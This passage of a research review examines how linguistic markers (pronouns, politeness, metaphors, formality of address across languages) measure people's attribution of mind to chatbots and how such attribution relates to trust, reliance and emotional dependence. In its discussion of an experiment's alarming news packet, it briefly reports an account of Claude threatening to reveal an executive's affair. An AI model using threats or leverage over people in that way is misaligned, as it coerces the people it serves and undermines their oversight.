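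For the packets about language models, the Bayes factor was 18 in favour of no difference between the two wordings, which is strong evidence that readers did not pick up the humanlike style. The result for recommendation systems was inconclusive. With both topics combined, the Bayes factor was 2.89 in favour of no difference.

After the alarming packet, people used more humanlike phrases than before. Hou and colleagues call the Bayes factor for this change, 2.67, strong evidence, but it is weak by their own scale, and in the same passage they call a Bayes factor of 2.89 weak. A Bayes factor of 2.67 would raise the probability of a change from 50 per cent to about 73 per cent.

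The pictures may also have contributed to the reported increase. Everyone described one picture before reading and a different one afterwards, and the second may have been easier to describe in human terms. The increase is only a change among the 97 readers of the alarming packet, not a comparison with the other readers.

The questions about losing control of AI also differed before and after, and this seems to have had a similar effect. Average agreement fell in all five groups, even falling slightly among people who had just read about catastrophe. This is probably because the later statements were harder to agree with, since one of them was that humans may be unable to turn advanced AI off. The warnings are unlikely to have reassured the people who read them.

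### If the subject changes the wording

If a better experiment confirmed that alarming articles make people describe chatbots in more human terms, a researcher tracking forum posts would see the score rise in any month with a lot of bad news about AI. That rise might only mean that people were discussing a different subject, even if they saw no more of a mind in chatbots than before.

The alarming packet may also have changed what people believe about AI. It included an account of an AI, Claude, that threatened to reveal an executive's affair. A reader might reasonably conclude that AI can plan, and then describe a chatbot that way. Hou and colleagues did not ask participants whether AI has mental capacities, so their results can't distinguish a change of belief from a change of vocabulary.

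They also left the alarming articles in their original wording, and one comprehension question was about what Claude had threatened to do, so it is hard to separate the effect of the subject from the effect of the language. A new study could give people alarming articles in humanlike and plain versions, show the two pictures in random order, and ask about the AI's mental capacities before and after. If wording changed but the capacity ratings did not, researchers should compare only posts about the same subject.

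### Seeing a mind and not mentioning it

People may also believe a chatbot has a mind without showing it in what they write. Someone who is convinced that a chatbot has feelings, but uses it only for spreadsheets, has little reason to say so. Someone else may keep quiet for fear of sounding foolish.

Counting only polite words would give a misleading picture of how people's requests to ChatGPT changed between 2023 and 2025. Šekrst and Karlić found that the share of requests and questions with politeness markers fell from 16.2 to 10.9 per cent. But users also increasingly left ChatGPT to work out what they wanted, and the share of task requests that did not name the task rose from 37.1 to 52.0 per cent. Where a user in 2023 might have written "translate this to English", one in 2025 might write just "to English", or paste in an essay with no instructions.

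Šekrst and Karlić conclude that users had come to treat ChatGPT as competent at inferring what they mean. If so, users became less polite while relying more on something like understanding. But people also type fragments into search engines, and ChatGPT users may have learned only that short prompts work. The people who shared conversations in 2025 probably also differed from those who did so in 2023. A preliminary sample from a Reddit community about prompting techniques showed the opposite trends.

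To find people who see a mind in a chatbot but don't show it in their messages, researchers would have to start with the questionnaire rather than the text. They could take users who credit a chatbot with a rich mental life and count how many wrote no marker of that belief in their last hundred messages. If 60 out of 100 such users wrote none, a text measure could identify at most 40 of them, however accurate its labels. The researchers could then ask those 60 why the chatbot had made a particular mistake. An answer like "it thought I meant the other file" would suggest that the user held the belief but hadn't had an occasion to express it.

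### When the errors cancel out

Researchers who defend text measures can reply that they don't need to read any individual's mind. If habit, grammar and pasted emails add the same amount to the score every year, a comparison between years removes them:

change in score = change due to mind attribution + change due to everything else

If the share of messages that contain a marker for unrelated reasons stays constant, the change in the score equals the change in the share that contain one because the user sees a mind in the AI. Suppose the first share is 20 per cent and the second is another 5 per cent. If the second grows to 8 per cent while the first stays at 20, the score rises from 25 to 28. Both scores are badly inflated, but the increase of 3 points is correct.

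This no longer works when people start using chatbots for different things. In the next example, nobody changes how they write about either subject:

| | Messages with a marker | Share of messages, first year | Share of messages, second year |
|---|---|---|---|
| Coding | 5% | 80% | 60% |
| Personal advice | 30% | 20% | 40% |

The overall rate still rises from 10 to 15 per cent, because more of the messages are about personal matters. Researchers can correct for this by calculating the rate the second year would have had with the first year's mix of tasks. Here that rate is 10 per cent, the same as in the first year.

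The published figures from Šekrst and Karlić allow the same kind of correction. The share of requests that named the task fell by 14.9 percentage points from 2023 to 2025. Follow-up messages name the task less often than opening ones, and the 2025 sample contained more of them. With the 2023 mix of opening and follow-up messages, the share would have fallen by about 14.0 points, so the change in mix explains only about one point. This correction can't account for unrecorded differences, such as who the users were. Following the same people over time, as the donated histories allow, is a better way to deal with those.

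Comparisons between groups are riskier, because groups can differ in how politely they write. Elsweiler and colleagues cite research in which women tended to hedge their requests to ChatGPT, while men tended to ask directly. A higher score for women could come entirely from that difference. Comparing how much each group changes over time would help, but not if the measure records only whether a message contains any marker.

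The same increase in mind attribution can raise one group's score less than another's if that group uses more markers out of habit. In two hypothetical groups, mind attribution alone would put a marker in 5 per cent of messages one year and 15 per cent the next. The first group also uses markers out of habit in 20 per cent of messages, and the second in 60 per cent. If the two causes are independent, the first group's score rises by 8 points and the second's by only 4, because more of the second group's messages already contained a marker. Counting each kind of marker separately would reduce this problem.

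A change in the interface is harder to correct for because it may affect both manners and beliefs. Lazebnik and colleagues varied the picture that represented the AI, and politeness faded more slowly when the picture was humanlike. Mehta and colleagues summarise an experiment in which 25 students were politer to ChatGPT when they spoke to it than when they typed, and it also seemed more conscious to them when they spoke. Researchers who subtracted the effect of voice as noise might therefore remove some of the mind attribution they wanted to measure. If a company introduces a voice feature to some users before others, researchers could compare the two groups' messages and their answers about the AI's mind over the same weeks.

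## Do the measures work in other languages and cultures?

When an American calls a chatbot "it", the word groups the chatbot with objects. The Finnish word for "it", *se*, may not do this, because Finns also call their friends *se* in everyday speech. Even with a perfect marker for each language, people in one country might see more of a mind in a chatbot than people in another because their cultures differ. A researcher who finds a difference between two countries therefore has to work out whether it comes from the language or the culture.

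Existing studies tell us little about this because most of the language they analyze is English, and much of it comes from Americans. Cheng and colleagues developed and tested AnthroScore on English text only. Yan and colleagues' simulations used only English conversations, labels and instructions. *A Taxonomy of Linguistic Expressions That Contribute To Anthropomorphism of Language Technologies* (2025), which classifies wording that makes an AI's output seem human, relied on annotators accustomed to American English. The paper says anthropomorphism probably takes different forms in other languages and cultures.

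### Where "he", "she" and "it" stop working

Many languages distinguish living beings from things in their grammar, which linguists call animacy marking. English does this through the contrast between "he" or "she" and "it", which both pronoun counts and AnthroScore depend on.

The German pronouns *er*, *sie* and *es* correspond to *he*, *she* and *it*, but they follow the grammatical gender of the noun. A chatbot is *er* because *der Chatbot* is masculine, as is the word for table. An AI is *sie* because *die KI* is feminine, and a language model is *es* because *das Sprachmodell* is neuter. One writer could use all three for the same program without a change in attitude. AnthroScore would fail for the same reason, since in "____ steht in der Küche" ("____ is standing in the kitchen"), *er* or *sie* could refer to a cook, a table or a lamp.

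French has only *il* and *elle*, which are used for both people and things, so the score would have no real equivalent of "it" for comparison. Abercrombie and colleagues note that Apple tells developers not to call Siri "she" or "her". English writers can easily follow this advice, but French writers have to choose *il* or *elle* or keep repeating the name.

Spanish and Italian speakers usually leave out the subject pronoun. "Le pregunté al chatbot y me dijo que no me preocupara" means "I asked the chatbot and it told me not to worry", but no word in the Spanish corresponds to "it". A translator has to add "it", "he" or "she", so a researcher who counted pronouns in translated Spanish posts would be counting the translator's choices. When Spanish speakers use *él* or *ella* as a subject, they nearly always mean a person. A researcher might therefore learn more from an unnecessary *ella* for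 a chatbot than from "she" in English, though *ella* would be much rarer.

In Mandarin, "he", "she" and "it" are all pronounced *tā* but written differently, as 他, 她 and 它. Counting pronouns could work on forum posts but not on speech, because the person or program transcribing it has to choose the character. Even in typed text, some writers may accept the first character their phone suggests.

Finnish pronouns don't distinguish "he" from "she", but standard written Finnish uses *hän* for people and *se* for things. In conversation, Finns also call each other *se*, so using it for a chatbot is weak evidence of how they see the chatbot. Using *hän* would be more informative, although Finns also use it jokingly or fondly for pets.

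Japanese speakers drop pronouns when the context allows, and the chatbot's word for "I" can influence the pronouns they do use. Japanese has several such words, which differ in formality and in the gender they suggest. According to *Silver-Tongued and Sundry* (2024), these words alone can shape whether people perceive ChatGPT as male or female. Even *watashi* written in its Chinese character, which might seem neutral, came across as somewhat feminine. A user who calls such a chatbot *kanojo* ("she") may simply be following the gender suggested by its word for "I".

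Cheng and colleagues suggest extending their method to other markers of animacy, and other languages have some promising candidates. Japanese has two verbs for "there is", *iru* for people and animals and *aru* for things. Mandarin speakers put a measure word between a number and a noun, and can count an AI assistant with *wèi*, a respectful word for people, or *tái*, a word for machines. Spanish puts *a* before a direct object that is a person, so someone who says "echo de menos a mi chatbot" ("I miss my chatbot") is using the form for a person, unlike in "echo de menos mi coche" ("I miss my car"). None of these markers is equivalent to the English "she", so each would need its own test against human judgement.

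### Is "tu" friendlier than "vous"?

Many languages make users choose between a familiar and a formal "you". Of the 51 languages in *MASSIVE* (2022), a collection of requests to a voice assistant, 21 have two levels of formality, eight have more than two, and in seven, speakers leave the pronoun out to be polite. The linguistic database that *MASSIVE* used had no information on another 11. Professional translators adapted the requests from English, so the pronouns reflect what the translators thought sounded natural rather than how users see the assistant.

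In French, even a blunt command shows whether the user has chosen the familiar or the formal form of address. "Résume ce texte" ("summarise this text") is familiar, and "Résumez ce texte" is formal. A user can avoid choosing by using the infinitive, "Résumer ce texte", as one would on a button label.

It is unclear what French speakers mean by choosing *tu* or *vous* with a chatbot. They say *tu* to friends, but also to children, dogs and God. A user who says *tu* to a chatbot may feel close to it, or may see no need to be formal with a machine. A user who says *vous* may be showing it the respect they would show a person, or may use *vous* with anyone unfamiliar. Age also matters, since some older speakers dislike *tu* and rarely use it outside the family. If the chatbot uses *tu* first, replying with *tu* is ordinary politeness.

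A change in the pronoun one person uses is better evidence. Between French-speaking adults, moving from *vous* to *tu* usually marks a change in the relationship. If a user makes that switch after three weeks with the same chatbot, a researcher can see it in the French text, whereas in English the user would have said "you" throughout. The researcher would still need to check that the chatbot had not switched first.

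Even finding the forms takes care. Russian uses the same pronoun for the formal "you" and the plural "you". The program in *When a Good Translation is Wrong in Context* (2019) therefore looks at verb endings and possessives as well as pronouns. In German, *Sie* at the start of a sentence can mean "she", "they" or the formal "you". In Italian, the formal "you" is *Lei*, which is also the word for "she", so a careless count of female pronouns would include cases where the writer meant "you".

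Translation into English loses the distinction between familiar and formal "you", and a system translating from English has to choose a form. In *DiaBLa* (2019), English and French speakers wrote to each other through machine translation. When the simpler of the two systems used *tu* or *vous* in consecutive sentences, it switched from one to the other in 58 of 134 cases. Today's systems are far better at keeping to one form, but they still have to guess which one an English speaker would have chosen.

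Politeness can also be part of a role. *Should We Respect LLMs?* (2024), a study of prompts in English, Chinese and Japanese, points out that staff in Japanese shops almost always use honorific language to customers. They haven't formed a special view of each customer's mind. Japanese users who write to a chatbot in polite verb forms may likewise be using the usual register for a request to a stranger.

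### Measures tried outside English

Half of the people who donated their ChatGPT data to Karnam and colleagues lived in Germany, Italy, Spain or France, which offers a rare chance to study several languages. But the researchers asked GPT-4o to look for second-person pronouns, and a Spaniard who writes "¿Puedes acortar esto?" ("Can you shorten this?") uses none, because the verb ending expresses the "you".

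If GPT-4o applied that rule literally, a Spanish user could seem to anthropomorphise ChatGPT only about a third as often as an American who writes the same things, because "you" was by far the most common cue. GPT-4o may have counted the verb ending instead. The researchers checked its labels on 50 conversations, but only about six of those would have come from each European country if donors everywhere contributed equally.

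People also use chatbots for different things in different languages. *Linguistic Landscape of Generative AI Perception* (2024) classified conversations from the public WildChat collection, which covers 68 languages. Conversation for its own sake made up about 7 per cent of the English chats, noticeably more than in other languages. English speakers could therefore score higher on social wording just because more of them came to chat. Mehta and colleagues published 1,500 prompts in English, Hindi and Spanish, sorted into five levels of politeness and checked by people. Researchers could use these to test whether a program detects politeness equally well in all three languages, but not whether it detects mind attribution.

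*Humanlike AI Design Increases Anthropomorphism but Yields Divergent Outcomes* (Schimmelpfennig, Diaz and colleagues, 2025) comes closest to a multilingual text measure. The researchers asked 1,100 people in ten countries what had made a chatbot seem human or not, and people answered in English or one of eight other languages. They translated a sample of the answers into English to develop 38 labels, such as "conversation flow" and "response speed", then had Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro apply the labels to all the answers in the original languages.

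The labels were not very dependable. Two researchers who coded the same 100 answers had an average kappa of 0.28, partly because many of the labels were rare. Gemini scored 0.53 out of 1 on a measure that combines precision and recall. The 100 answers covered nine languages, and about 11 answers per language is too few to show whether Gemini did worse in Hindi than in German.

Even so, one difference is too large for labelling mistakes to explain easily. On a rating scale, 75 per cent of participants placed the chatbot on the "conscious" side, yet fewer than 0.5 per cent mentioned consciousness in their own words. They wrote about how the conversation flowed (32 per cent), whether the chatbot understood their point of view (24 per cent) and how fast it replied (23 per cent). The question asked for cues, so people who believed the chatbot was conscious had no particular reason to say so. But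 a text measure that counted only mentions of consciousness would have found almost nothing in any of the ten countries.

### Do people in some countries see more of a mind in AI?

Researchers often expect people in East Asia to be more inclined to see minds in machines. One reason they give is animism, the belief that spirits inhabit natural and even manufactured objects, which is part of Japan's Shinto tradition. *Imagining Others’ Minds* cites a study in which adults in China and India scored higher than Americans on the 2010 questionnaire about fish, mountains and machines.

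*Different models of anthropomorphism across cultures and ontological limits in current frameworks* (Spatola, Marchesi and Wykowska, 2022) investigated how animism relates to people's views of a humanoid robot. New Savanna's *There is cultural variability in attitudes toward chatbots* (2025) reprints the abstract of two studies by Folk, Wu and Heine about imagined conversations with chatbots. Schimmelpfennig and colleagues had people talk to a real chatbot and, in a second experiment, varied how humanlike it was.

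| Study | Participants | What they judged | Data | Main result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Spatola and colleagues, first experiment | 270 people in 27 countries | Pictures of a robot | Questionnaires only | People with more animist beliefs saw the robot as more human |
| Spatola and colleagues, second experiment | 99 in Korea, 54 in Japan, 81 in Germany, 79 in the US | Pictures of a robot | Questionnaires only | Animism had different effects in East and West |
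| Folk, Wu and Heine | 1,659 in two studies, the first with 675 students of East Asian or European background | Imagined chats | Questionnaires only | East Asian participants were more positive |
| Schimmelpfennig and colleagues, first study | 200 in the US and 100 in each of nine other countries | A real chat of about four minutes | Questionnaires, open answers | Averages of 3.98 and 3.29 out of 5 in two groups of countries |
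| Schimmelpfennig and colleagues, second study | 400 in each of six countries | A more or less humanlike chatbot | Questionnaires, chat logs, a game with money | Humanlike design raised ratings by 0.39 points |

These results don't fully agree. Folk, Wu and Heine concluded that East Asian participants were more positive because they anthropomorphised technology more. But when people in ten countries used a chatbot, those in Japan and South Korea rated it relatively low for humanlikeness, as did those in Germany and the United States. Ratings were high in Indonesia, Mexico, India, Nigeria, Egypt and Brazil.

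Part of the explanation may be that imagining a chatbot is different from using one, a limitation that PsyPost's *East Asians more open to chatbot companionship than Westerners* also mentions. A person can be open to the idea of a machine with a mind and still doubt that the chatbot they are using has one.

The gap between the two groups of countries is about 0.57 standard deviations, a medium-sized difference. This probably overstates the true gap, because Schimmelpfennig and colleagues sorted the countries into groups after seeing their averages. Differences in how people answer questionnaires may also have contributed, since people in some countries choose the ends of a scale more readily than people in others. GPT-4o may also have been more fluent in some languages than in others. It answered in each person's language, but its instructions were always in English.

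In the second study, the most humanlike version had a human emoji, a name, a casual style and more warmth. According to the paper's abstract, humanlike design increased anthropomorphism in all the countries, but the results show a significant increase only in Brazil, Germany and the United States, not in Egypt, India or Japan. Schimmelpfennig and colleagues treat this difference between countries as a sign of cultural variation.

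The study found a significant effect in only three of the six countries, but that may just reflect small samples. The overall effect was about 0.32 standard deviations, and each country had about 100 people per version. With samples of that size, an effect that was exactly the same everywhere would reach significance in a given country about 62 per cent of the time, or in three or four of the six countries.

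People also sent about 0.25 standard deviations more messages to the more humanlike chatbot. To study message length, the researchers rescaled each person's average within their country, from 0 for the shortest to 1 for the longest. This keeps German's long words from being mistaken for enthusiasm, but it also removes any real difference between countries. The rescaled figures can therefore show whether the design had an effect within Germany, but not whether Germans write longer messages than Brazilians.

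### When the same answer means different things

Spatola and colleagues raise a harder problem than sample size. Their participants saw 13 short picture stories about a robot called iCub and rated how well a mechanical sentence ("iCub is scanning the environment") and a mental one ("iCub is interested in these objects") described each. They also moved a slider between the outlines of a robot and a human.

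The statistical model explained 12.9 per cent of the variation in how humanlike Western participants judged the robot to be, but only 0.2 per cent among East Asian participants. The pattern reversed for how much participants preferred mental descriptions, with 3.5 per cent explained among Western participants and 11.9 per cent among East Asian participants. Spatola and colleagues conclude that Westerners think of a mind as something human, while East Asians can see a mind in a robot without seeing the robot as humanlike. If so, "Does this robot have a mind?" would mean something close to "Is it like a human?" in Germany and something closer to "Can it think and feel?" in Korea.

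The evidence for that important possibility is thin. The researchers fitted a separate model to each group, which doesn't by itself show that the groups differ. A rough calculation, assuming that animism accounts for all the variation the models explained, suggests that the first contrast is unlikely to be due to chance, but the second could easily be. Nearly two thirds of the East Asian group were Korean. East Asian participants were only slightly more animist than Western ones, and region accounted for about 1 per cent of the variation in animism.

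Translation can also change what a question means. The Spanish word *conciencia* means both "consciousness" and "conscience", so a person who is asked whether a chatbot has *conciencia* may be thinking about whether it knows right from wrong.

Researchers call the property at stake measurement invariance. A measure has it if people who attribute the same amount of mind get the same score on average, whichever group they belong to. For a linguistic marker, a simple version is:

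marker rate = baseline + slope × mind attribution

The baseline is how often the marker appears for reasons other than mind attribution, such as grammar or manners. The slope is how much that rate rises with each point of mind attribution. Suppose people in two countries both attribute 3 points out of 10. In the first, the baseline is 5 per cent and the slope is 2 percentage points, so the marker appears in 11 per cent of messages. In the second, the slope is the same, but custom raises the baseline to 15 per cent, so the marker appears in 21 per cent. People in the second country seem to see much more of a mind in AI, but the whole difference comes from custom.

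As with comparisons between years, a constant baseline cancels out when researchers compare changes, but the comparison is valid only if the slopes are equal. If the second country's slope is 4, the same 2-point rise in attribution adds 8 points to its rate instead of 4, so comparing the changes would mislead. To compare the countries' averages, researchers also need the baselines to match.

### Testing a marker in two languages

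A first test could use English and Spanish, because many people speak both. The marker could be a mental-state verb with the AI as its subject, such as "it thought" or *pensó*. Researchers could count this marker even when a Spanish sentence omits the subject pronoun, because the verb is still there.

Participants would read about a traveller sent to the wrong platform by a station clerk, a chatbot or a ticket machine, and explain in their own words why it happened. The clerk and the ticket machine show how each language uses the marker for something with a mind and for something without one. In this invented set of results, the raw scores for the chatbot differ by 8 points:

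| Share of explanations with the marker | English | Spanish |
|---|---|---|
| Station clerk | 70% | 50% |
| Chatbot | 34% | 26% |
| Ticket machine | 10% | 10% |

But the chatbot is 40 per cent of the way from machine to clerk in both languages (24 points out of 60 in English and 16 out of 40 in Spanish). Spanish speakers in this example use fewer mental verbs for everyone. The calculation assumes that both groups see equally little mind in a ticket machine. That would be risky where animist beliefs are common, so the researchers should ask participants how much mind they see in the machine.

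Researchers could separate language from culture by randomly assigning bilingual people to write in English or Spanish. If the two groups score differently, the wording is at least partly responsible, although switching languages may also bring different customs to mind. If they score the same, but people in Mexico and the United States differ, a difference between the countries becomes a more likely explanation.

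The researchers should also compare people who give the chatbot the same ratings for specific capacities, such as planning or feeling pain. If 20 per cent of English speakers and 30 per cent of Spanish speakers with the same ratings use the marker, its baseline or slope differs between the two languages. Detecting a gap that large would take about 290 people in each group. The ratings may also have a different baseline or slope in each language, so the researchers still need the clerk, the ticket machine and the bilinguals.

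People fluent in each language would have to label the original text, and the researchers would have to report any LLM judge's mistakes separately for English and Spanish. If the slopes were equal but the baselines differed, researchers could use the marker to compare how a new voice feature changed attribution in Mexico and in the United States, but not to tell in which country people see more of a mind in chatbots.

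## Do people who talk this way trust AI more, or rely on it too much?

Suppose a chatbot tells a user that two medicines are safe to take together. She trusts the chatbot if she is willing to take its word, and she relies on it if she swallows both pills. Doing so is overreliance if the chatbot was wrong, or if she should have asked a pharmacist first. People who trust an AI may never act on its output, and people in a hurry may act on it without much trust.

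The usual worry about people who see a mind in AI is that they will rely on it too much, but most of the evidence is about trust rather than reliance.

### Metaphors for AI and trust in it

In the largest study of language and trust, *From tools to thieves*, Cheng, Lee and colleagues (2025) asked American adults for the best metaphor for how AI works, in the form "AI is like ... because ...". They recruited about 1,000 people a month between May 2023 and August 2024, with gaps, and collected 11,790 usable metaphors. They discarded another 276 answers that closely resembled ones ChatGPT had written.

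A program sorted the metaphors into 50 clusters by meaning, which the researchers merged into 20 by hand. The most common metaphors compared AI to a tool or a brain (10 per cent each), a search engine (9 per cent), and an assistant or a robot (8 per cent each). Only 2 per cent compared AI to a friend, 1 per cent to a god and 0.5 per cent to a thief.

The researchers then scored each metaphor for humanlikeness, warmth and competence. They counted it as humanlike if its AnthroScore was above zero, as it was for "AI is a teacher". For warmth and competence, they used word embeddings to measure whether a metaphor was closer in meaning to words such as "friendly" or to their opposites. Some of these scores are obviously wrong. For example, "Shoddy thief" and "It grinds my gears" were both scored as warm.

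Over the period, the share of humanlike metaphors rose by 34 per cent and average warmth by 41 per cent, while competence fell by 8 per cent, all relative to their starting levels. People compared AI more often to a friend, teacher or assistant, and less often to a computer or search engine.

Some of that rise may come from changes in who took part, because the researchers asked different people each month. Men made up half the sample in May 2023 but 38 per cent in January 2024, and the share of white participants fell from 74 to 64 per cent. Women and people of colour gave more humanlike metaphors, so the average could have risen even if nobody's view of AI had changed. About two thirds of the participants had at least a bachelor's degree, a far higher share than among American adults, although Cheng and colleagues describe their samples as nationally representative.

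After giving a metaphor, participants rated their trust in AI by saying how much they agreed that its output would be accurate, that it would benefit most people, and that it would be safe to use. They also rated their willingness to adopt AI, for example by relying on its information or sharing their feelings with it. This second measure records what people said they would be willing to do, so it is another measure of trust rather than a measure of reliance.

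The researchers tested how much of the variation in these answers they could explain, adding information in three steps:

| Information in the model | Trust | Willingness to adopt AI |
|---|---|---|
| Demographics and AI use | 12% | 10% |
| The same, plus the 20 metaphor groups | 15% | 13% |
| The same, plus humanlikeness, warmth and competence | 21% | 18% |

The metaphors therefore added 9 percentage points for trust and 8 for willingness to adopt. That is a lot for a sentence or two from each person, but humanlikeness seems to have contributed little of it. On the five-point trust scale, the model predicted a difference of 1.26 points between the coldest and warmest metaphors, 1.23 between the least and most competent, and 0.24 between the least and most humanlike.

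Those figures probably exaggerate how much more warmth matters than humanlikeness. Few people's metaphors were at either extreme of the warmth scale, whereas the study mostly treated humanlikeness as a yes-or-no label. If the statistical model did so too, 0.24 is the whole difference in trust between someone who gives a humanlike metaphor and someone who doesn't. Two people whose warmth scores differed by a fifth of the scale would differ in trust by about the same amount.

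A humanlike metaphor can also go with distrust. People who called AI a thief trusted it 0.60 points less than the model would otherwise have predicted. A thief has intentions, so this metaphor attributes more of a mind to AI than "library" does, but it also implies that AI is untrustworthy.

The order of the questions may have strengthened all these links. Someone who has just written that AI is like a wise old friend may feel inconsistent calling it untrustworthy a minute later.

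### Groups that use humanlike metaphors

If describing AI as humanlike always went with trusting it, groups that did more of one should do more of the other. This was true of two of the three comparisons in the metaphor study:

| Group | Trust in AI | Humanlike metaphors | Competence of metaphors |
|---|---|---|---|
| Women and non-binary people, compared with men | Lower | More | Lower |
| People of colour, compared with white people | Higher | More | Higher |
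| Older people, compared with those aged 18 to 37 | Higher | More | Lower |

Women and non-binary people often compared AI to a robot or a genie, while men more often chose a teacher, a search engine or a computer. People of colour were more likely to choose a genie or a god. Older people were more likely to choose a friend, and they trusted AI more even though their metaphors made it sound less competent. So neither humanlikeness nor competence went along with higher trust in every comparison.

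Cheng and colleagues suggest that groups who describe AI with more humanlike metaphors are at higher risk of relying on it too much. Their data can't support this, because they didn't observe anyone using AI. The suggestion is also doubtful for women, because they trusted AI less than men did.

### Attachment style in ChatGPT histories

In *Do Attachment Styles Shape ChatGPT Usage?*, Wang, Li and colleagues (2026) surveyed 168 ChatGPT users aged 18 to 25. They analysed 19,930 spontaneous messages from the 105 users whose chat histories were long enough and mostly in English. The survey measured attachment anxiety, which includes a fear of abandonment, and attachment avoidance, which is discomfort with closeness.

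More anxious users trusted ChatGPT more, and more avoidant users trusted it less. Together, the two traits accounted for 10.8 per cent of the variation in trust. The researchers measured trust with a single statement, "I trust ChatGPT to provide accurate information for my needs". Anxious users were also more likely to say that ChatGPT had changed how they write and learn. This is self-reported reliance, but not necessarily over-reliance, since taking a suggestion about writing style may be sensible.

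They were not significantly more worried about relying on ChatGPT too heavily. They may still have done so, since people who never check an answer may not find out that it was wrong.

The anxious users' messages contained more emotional words (a correlation of 0.31), more words such as "I" and "my" (0.28), and more social words, including "you". But this was a plain word count, so "love" in one participant's message to ChatGPT, "Can you please love me?", would count the same as "love" in "I love this song".

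Wang and colleagues tried to leave out pasted homework by analysing only messages of fewer than 20 words. However, they report an average length of 19.4 words, which is impossible if every message had at most 19, so it is unclear how much pasted text remained.

The study links emotional wording to attachment anxiety, and attachment anxiety to trust, but those two links don't show that the wording predicts trust. If attachment anxiety correlates at about 0.3 with both wording and trust, and is the only thing connecting them, they will correlate at only about 0.09 (0.3 × 0.3). If other things connect them too, the correlation could be anywhere from -0.82 to 1. The researchers have both measures for the same people and could calculate it directly, but they would need nearly 1,000 users to have a good chance of detecting a correlation as small as 0.09.

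### Friendly, capable or humanlike

Experiments can show what raises trust, because researchers can change one feature of a chatbot at a time. In *Anthropomorphism and Trust in Human-Large Language Model Interactions*, Kadambi, D'Elia and colleagues (2026) had 115 people, mostly of student age, each hold 18 exchanges with versions of Google's Gemini 2.0. For 58 participants, the researchers varied how warm and how competent the chatbot was. For the other 57, they varied its cognitive empathy (working out what someone feels) and affective empathy (seeming to share the feeling). Participants rated each version on scales from 1 to 7.

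| Feature raised from its lowest to its highest level | Change in humanlikeness | Change in trust |
|---|---|---|
| Warmth | +1.31 | +0.60 |
| Competence | No significant change | +2.31 |
| Cognitive empathy | +0.37 | +0.50 |
| Affective empathy | +0.49 | No significant change |

Affective empathy made the chatbot seem more humanlike without raising trust, and so did discussing relationships or a healthy lifestyle rather than biology or history. Competence raised trust but didn't make the chatbot seem more humanlike.

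The effect of competence is reassuring, because people ought to trust a chatbot less when it gives poor answers. It is more concerning that warmth raised trust by more than half a point, since a friendly tone doesn't make a statement about biology any more accurate. But participants only rated their trust and didn't have to act on anything the chatbot told them.

A designer or journalist can also make a product sound humanlike through wording alone. Inie, Druga and colleagues (2024), in *From "AI" to Probabilistic Automation*, tested such descriptions with 954 people and 16 invented products, including a language tutor, a drone and an app that checks skin. Participants chose between two products of the same kind. One product's description, picked at random, used humanlike wording, such as verbs of knowing or deciding, and the other avoided it.

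When people chose which product they would trust for their own use, they picked the one with the humanlike description 2,544 times out of 4,985, or 51 per cent. The margin of error is at least 1.4 points either way, so the result is consistent with no effect but not with a large one across all the products. Results were similar when people judged which product would work better for users in general.

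Preferences differed between some products. For personal assistants and recommendation systems, people chose the humanlike version about 56 per cent of the time in the first study and 55 per cent in the second, even though the second study used a different kind of humanlike wording. For drones, the figure was 43 per cent in the first study and close to half in the second. With this many comparisons, a few would look significant by chance, but the repeated result for assistants and recommendation systems suggests that people accept humanlike wording more readily for some products.

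Many participants said they distrusted both products and picked the less dangerous one. A forced choice can't show whether humanlike wording made people trust a product enough to use it. Inie and colleagues' study, like the experiment with humanlike and plain articles about AI, tested the effect of reading someone else's words. People who come up with humanlike wording themselves may be quite different from people who read it.

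### Taking a chatbot's advice

One of the studies, a 2025 survey by Colombatto and colleagues about ChatGPT's mental capacities, also measured reliance. Participants did a decision-making task in which they could revise their choices after seeing advice from a language model. People who credited ChatGPT with more intelligence were much more likely to take the advice, while those who credited it with more capacity for feeling were less likely to. The researchers also found strong evidence that people who see more consciousness in ChatGPT don't take more of its advice.

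Perhaps people think that feelings get in the way of good judgement, or want calculation rather than sympathy from an adviser. If these results also hold for language, the two effects could cancel out in a text score that adds both kinds of attribution. The researcher would then wrongly conclude that mind attribution is unrelated to reliance.

The result for intelligence doesn't show that seeing a mind in AI leads to overreliance. If a chatbot knows more than its users, they are right to rate it as intelligent and to take its advice. Researchers can detect overreliance only by looking at what people do when the advice is wrong or when they have good reason to check it.

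### Emotional dependence and heavy use

Emotional dependence is different from both trust and overreliance. Fang, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *How AI and Human Behaviors Shape Psychosocial Effects of Chatbot Use*, define it by distress at being separated from a chatbot and a feeling of needing it. Someone who feels this way can still check the chatbot's arithmetic, and an accountant with no attachment to a chatbot can copy a wrong figure from it into a tax return.

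Fang and colleagues give the full results of the month-long trial with 981 ChatGPT users that Phang and colleagues summarise. Dependence was generally low, averaging 1.45 on a scale from 1 to 5 after the first week. In analyses the researchers describe as exploratory, dependence at the end of the month was higher among people who trusted the chatbot more, saw it as a friend, or thought it shared their emotions. Thinking that a chatbot shares one's emotions is close to attributing experience to it. But the researchers asked about these perceptions only at the end, when they also measured final dependence, so the answers don't show which came first.

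People who used the chatbot for longer each day were more dependent on it, lonelier, and less sociable with other people at the end of the study. The researchers asked everyone to use it for at least five minutes a day, but some people chose to use it for much longer. So heavy use might have made people dependent, or people who were becoming dependent might have used it more.

Fang and colleagues randomly assigned people to use a chatbot by text or in one of two voice versions. For the same amount of daily use, people with either voice were less emotionally dependent than people who typed. One might have expected the opposite, since a voice could make a chatbot seem more human. The researchers conclude that a more humanlike design doesn't necessarily lead to worse outcomes.

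That comparison is weaker evidence than a randomised trial normally provides. People who used the engaging voice averaged 6.2 minutes a day, and people who used text averaged 4.4. Comparing them at the same amount of use therefore means comparing ordinary voice users with unusually keen text users. Keen users may be more prone to dependence to begin with, which would make text look worse than it is.

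Phang and colleagues also ran automatic classifiers on the conversations of ordinary ChatGPT users outside the trial. They found emotional language more often among heavy users of the voice mode than among a random sample of voice users. Most of this language came from a small group. Among about 6,000 heavy users, most almost never triggered a typical classifier, while a few triggered it in more than half their conversations. A sample of a few hundred people might include hardly any of these few, who may be the users for whom dependence is a real problem.

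Long conversations can exaggerate the link between heavy use and this kind of wording. In the trial, a conversation counted as emotional if the classifier flagged any message in it. If a classifier wrongly flags 2 per cent of messages, it will flag about 10 per cent of five-message conversations and 64 per cent of fifty-message ones, even if none contains emotional language. Phang and colleagues noted this problem and ran a separate analysis to adjust for it. Anyone who compares markers with time spent chatting should count them per message.

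### What causes what

People might trust AI because they see a mind in it, or they might start to describe it warmly because they already trust it. Frequent use might also lead to both. The studies contain some evidence for each explanation and don't rule any out.

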